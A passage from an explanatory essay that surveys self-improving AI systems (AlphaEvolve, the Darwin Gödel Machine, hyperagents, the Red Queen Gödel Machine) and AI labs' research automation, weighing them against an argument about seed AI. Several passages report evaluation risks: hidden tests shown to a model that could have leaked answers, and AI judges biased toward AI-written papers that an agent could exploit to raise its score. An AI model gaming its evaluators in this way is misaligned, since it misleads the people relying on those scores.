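1. **Setup.** A person describes the problem and supplies a first program, usually a poor one, along with an evaluator, which is a program that scores solutions.
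2. **Variation.** AlphaEvolve takes programs from its database and puts them in a prompt. Google's Gemini models then propose changes to the code. A fast model contributes many ideas and a stronger one contributes better ones.
3. **Fitness test.** The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. **Selection.** Correct programs with high scores go into the database. AlphaEvolve also preserves some variety, for instance by evolving several populations separately.
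5. **Repetition.** The search returns to step 2.

Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires.

AlphaEvolve's most relevant result for the bootstrapping problem is a faster way to train Gemini, the model it uses. AlphaEvolve made one frequently used piece of the training code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. At that speed, the code takes 1/1.23, or about 81%, of the time it took before. Since saving 19% of the code's time saved 1% of the total, the code must have accounted for only about 5% of training time, and making it infinitely fast would have saved no more than that. Halving the training time would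 take 69 successive savings of 1%.

Faster training also lowers the cost of producing the same model without making it more intelligent. Google could spend the savings on training a larger model, but the extra intelligence would come from the model's size.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company now regularly uses the AlphaEvolve system to design its AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for managing a computer's short-term storage, a task that had taken people months. The company selected these examples as the system's greatest successes, so they don't show how often it fails. The method also works without Google's own software. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same kind that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

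People still have to say what counts as success. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. Google DeepMind could set up most of its mathematical experiments in a few hours, but other problems are harder to specify. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months refining their goals for AlphaEvolve, because they discovered some of the constraints only after seeing its early results. Ashby's machine likewise depended on its designer to specify the problem.

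### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that changes more of itself than AlphaEvolve, which does not rewrite its own search procedure. The system starts with a coding agent made up of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent can rewrite this program, but the model stays the same.

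The main experiment produced 80 new agents, each in five steps:

1. **Choosing a parent.** The system picks an agent from an archive of those it has already made.
2. **Diagnosis.** Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads a record of the parent failing at a coding task and proposes one general improvement.
3. **Self-modification.** The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code.
4. **Testing.** The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most successful agents go on to a total of 200.
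5. **Archiving.** The system keeps every agent that can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5 if it has no children and 0.05 if it has nine. One that solves only 20% and has no children has a weight of 0.047. So the search is about as likely to try something new with a poor agent as to return for a tenth time to a good one.

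On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it tried, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view and replace a few lines instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Most programmers would recognise these ideas, but nobody had told the system to use them.

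Some of the improvements also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the final SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the original agent. But the changes found on Polyglot with o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, hardly helped stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on Polyglot rose only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

### What self-modification and the archive contribute

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed:

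| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50-task subset) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

When the first agent made all the changes, the system still gained 19 percentage points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, in which agents modified themselves. Most of the improvement therefore came from an ordinary search by a designer that never got better. Self-modification may have contributed less than the remaining 11 points, because the full system probably used more computation. A full run cost about $22,000, and a run without self-modification cost about $10,000.

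The archive was even more important. Without it, one bad change became the starting point for everything that followed. The archive let the system return to an earlier agent and also build on agents that looked worse at first. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a system that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected them.

Self-modification also made failures less common. About 51% of the new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every change. Eurisko had never changed its control code without causing bugs, probably because it had far less programming knowledge than Claude.

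Besides the model and the benchmarks, people supplied the rule for choosing parents, which the system could not change, and gave o1 advice about what makes a good agent. They also showed o1 the hidden tests that a correct solution had to pass. This meant o1 could have leaked the answers, although the team found no sign of that in the logs or the new code.

The design also assumes, as its makers acknowledge, that an agent that gets better at coding tasks gets better at improving itself. This is reasonable for an agent that improves itself by editing code, but it would not hold for one selected for writing poetry.

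### Selecting and improving the improver

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine as a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. This system chooses which agent to build on by the combined success rate of the agent and all its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 10 of 40, for a combined 22 of 60, or 37%. Another agent solves 8 of 20, but its descendants solve 30 of 40, for a combined 63%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually build on the second.

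*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a proof that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure for every agent would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. The proof does not provide an efficient way to find those values. In practice, a system has to estimate an agent's value from the descendants it has already tested, and a new agent has none.

The agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine* could not change the step in which o1 decides what to improve, and people had written that step for coding tasks. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites the whole program, including itself.

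The team first had hyperagents predict whether conferences had accepted or rejected AI papers. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. After 100 rounds, the best hyperagent matched the real decisions for a median of 71% of test papers across five runs. When the original meta agent made every change, the median score was still zero after 100 rounds. The hyperagents had therefore turned a meta agent that usually couldn't produce a better task agent into one that could.

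This is encouraging evidence that a system can overcome its own inability to improve, but the obstacle was a format that a human programmer could probably have fixed in minutes. When people rewrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions for the new task, it scored 59%, and the difference from 71% was not statistically significant. The clearest benefit of hyperagents is that people no longer have to adapt the improvement procedure to each task.

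The skill of improving agents also carried over to new work. The team took hyperagents evolved on paper review and robot control and gave them a different task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds, they produced graders that agreed with human experts 63% of the time. The original meta agent's median was zero. Transferring only the evolved meta agents gave 62%, while transferring only the task agents gave 10%, so almost all the benefit came from the meta agents, which make the improvements.

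The evolved meta agents added a memory for plans and explanations, and a record of which changes had raised scores. A similar record had helped Eurisko's simulated animals.

But most of this advantage disappeared in longer runs. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could continue to change, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64% and those starting afresh reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say they have not established that improvement accelerates or continues without limit. They kept the underlying language model, the tasks and the procedure for scoring agents fixed.

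### Letting the tests evolve

A fixed test can't measure further improvement once a system reaches the top score, and many kinds of work have no automatic test at all. To address these problems, *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets AI judges evolve alongside the agents they score. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too.

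In each stage of the search, one judge scores all the agents that need a judge, while rival judges evolve. The system evaluates the rivals on examples that people or software tests have already marked. If the best rival does better than the current judge on these examples, it replaces that judge at the end of the stage. The system then discards the old judge's scores, since comparing them with the new judge's would mix two standards.

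On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the team used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with limited reasoning. The model solved 68.8% of the test tasks with a standard agent program. A search with fixed tests raised this to 75%, and a search that added an evolving code reviewer reached 82.1%. If there were 56 test tasks, which would fit these percentages, the reviewer's advantage came from four of them. The reviewer's advantage was smaller on Polyglot, where the search scored 71.7% with it and 69.9% without it.

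The method also worked to some extent where no automatic test existed. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers from the evolved writing agent, compared with 21.8% for an agent evolved under a fixed reviewer. No human reviewer read the papers. An agent evolved to write mathematical proofs scored 4.33 out of 7, while a program that people had designed for olympiad problems scored 4.07. But one of the three AI graders had come from the same search as the agent. Without that grader, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08, so the evolved agent was no better.

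The Red Queen system shows that a fitness test can improve during a search, which partly answers the worry that candidates will become too advanced for the test to judge. But its judges improve only by agreeing more closely with existing human decisions or software tests, which provide little guidance once the work is too advanced for the people who made them.

### Loops without an outside test

Early experiments asked a language model to judge its own answers without any outside tests. Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind hyperagents) review several of these experiments in their paper proposing an introspection threshold. In Self-Refine, a 2023 method, a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer, but the answers stopped improving after a few rounds. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback,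 and often made their answers worse by revising them. Another study from that year found that models often failed to fix mistakes even when told where they were.

A model can lower its score by revising its own answers. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and then reviews its answers. It fixes 30% of the wrong ones, which gains 6, but spoils 10% of the right ones, which loses 8, so its score falls to 78. If an outside test identified the wrong answers, the model could revise only those and score 86 with the same skill at fixing mistakes.

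These studies used models that are now far behind the best, and a better model might spoil fewer correct answers. But a model's judgement can also be biased, as Iacob and colleagues found in 2026 with reviewers based on the much newer GPT-5.5. Even after a reviewer was evolved to match human decisions on papers, it accepted AI-written ones 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. A writing agent selected by such a reviewer could improve its score by sounding more like an AI, without doing better research.

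The team corrected this by rewarding later reviewers for rejecting AI papers that earlier reviewers had accepted. The new reviewer accepted human and AI papers at similar rates and still matched 80% of the human decisions. But nobody had checked whether the rejected papers were bad. People had decided that AI-written papers should not have an advantage and changed the test to remove it.

One hyperagent could detect a mistake in its paper reviewing because it had outside feedback, in the form of the conferences' real decisions. After a change to its reviewing instructions, it accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell from 61% to 52%. In its next note, it identified this as an overcorrection and proposed stricter criteria.

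### AI research at the laboratories

AI companies now use their models in a growing share of their own research, but most of the figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic, for example, tests how much Claude can speed up code for training an AI model. It reports that Claude made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. Progress on this task is easy to measure, but the result doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times as fast, because engineers have usually already removed most of the inefficiencies from a company's real training code. For comparison, AlphaEvolve's change to Gemini's code cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

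In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The company reports no sustained doubling of its rate of progress.

These findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the original time, so research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly. Progress could speed up more if AI also helped people with the remaining work, or enabled experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried.

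The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

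Independent evidence is more mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and researchers may be reluctant to accept someone else's different answer to their own question. The results still fit the pattern in the other experiments that agents do best when a program can check whether they have succeeded. A program can't check whether an agent has correctly judged what a set of experiments shows.

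### What the results mean for the premises

The Darwin Gödel Machine is evidence against the strict choice in premise 2 between having a theory and testing blindly. It had no theory of intelligence, so premise 3 was true of it, but it still found better tools for its agents. Claude's knowledge of programming ruled out most useless changes in advance, and tests selected among the rest. The Darwin Gödel Machine made only 80 agents, whereas AI Programmer, which had no such knowledge, needed thousands of generations to produce a program that printed "hi".

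A sceptic could object that these agents were not more intelligent, so the system hadn't found the kind of change that premise 1 requires. Better tools may only have let Claude use ability it already had. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on introspection, say it is still contested whether improvements made without retraining a model do more than this. The objection is stronger if "intelligence" means what the model can do in principle. If it means success at a range of tasks, as Legg and Hutter define it, better tools can raise it, although these experiments covered only a narrow range.

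The results also weaken premise 4, but they don't test its most expensive case. A benchmark of coding tasks was enough to guide the search, without a general measure of intelligence. The 80 agents cost about $22,000 to make and test, or roughly $275 each. They were this cheap because they all used the same trained model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also well below human level at many tasks, so the experiment is weak evidence about the cost of searching among human-level agents.

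Whether these systems started improving on their own depends on what help is allowed. Any seed AI gets its first abilities from its makers, so a model trained on human writing is a fair starting point. Its makers could also give it a benchmark before leaving it to work. By that standard, the Darwin Gödel Machine did start on its own, since its agents wrote the code for every change after the team set it running.

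But by choosing the benchmark, the team supplied some of the understanding that, according to the objection, the first system lacks. The team had already judged that coding skill would make an agent better at improving itself. When people applied the original system to paper review without adapting it, its median score stayed at zero. Someone had to notice that the method didn't suit the new task and change it.

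A system working alone would have to notice when its benchmark had stopped measuring useful progress, choose a better one, and eventually improve the model as well as the software around it. Good performance on a test that people chose is evidence that the system could do the engineering, but doesn't show that it could have chosen the test.
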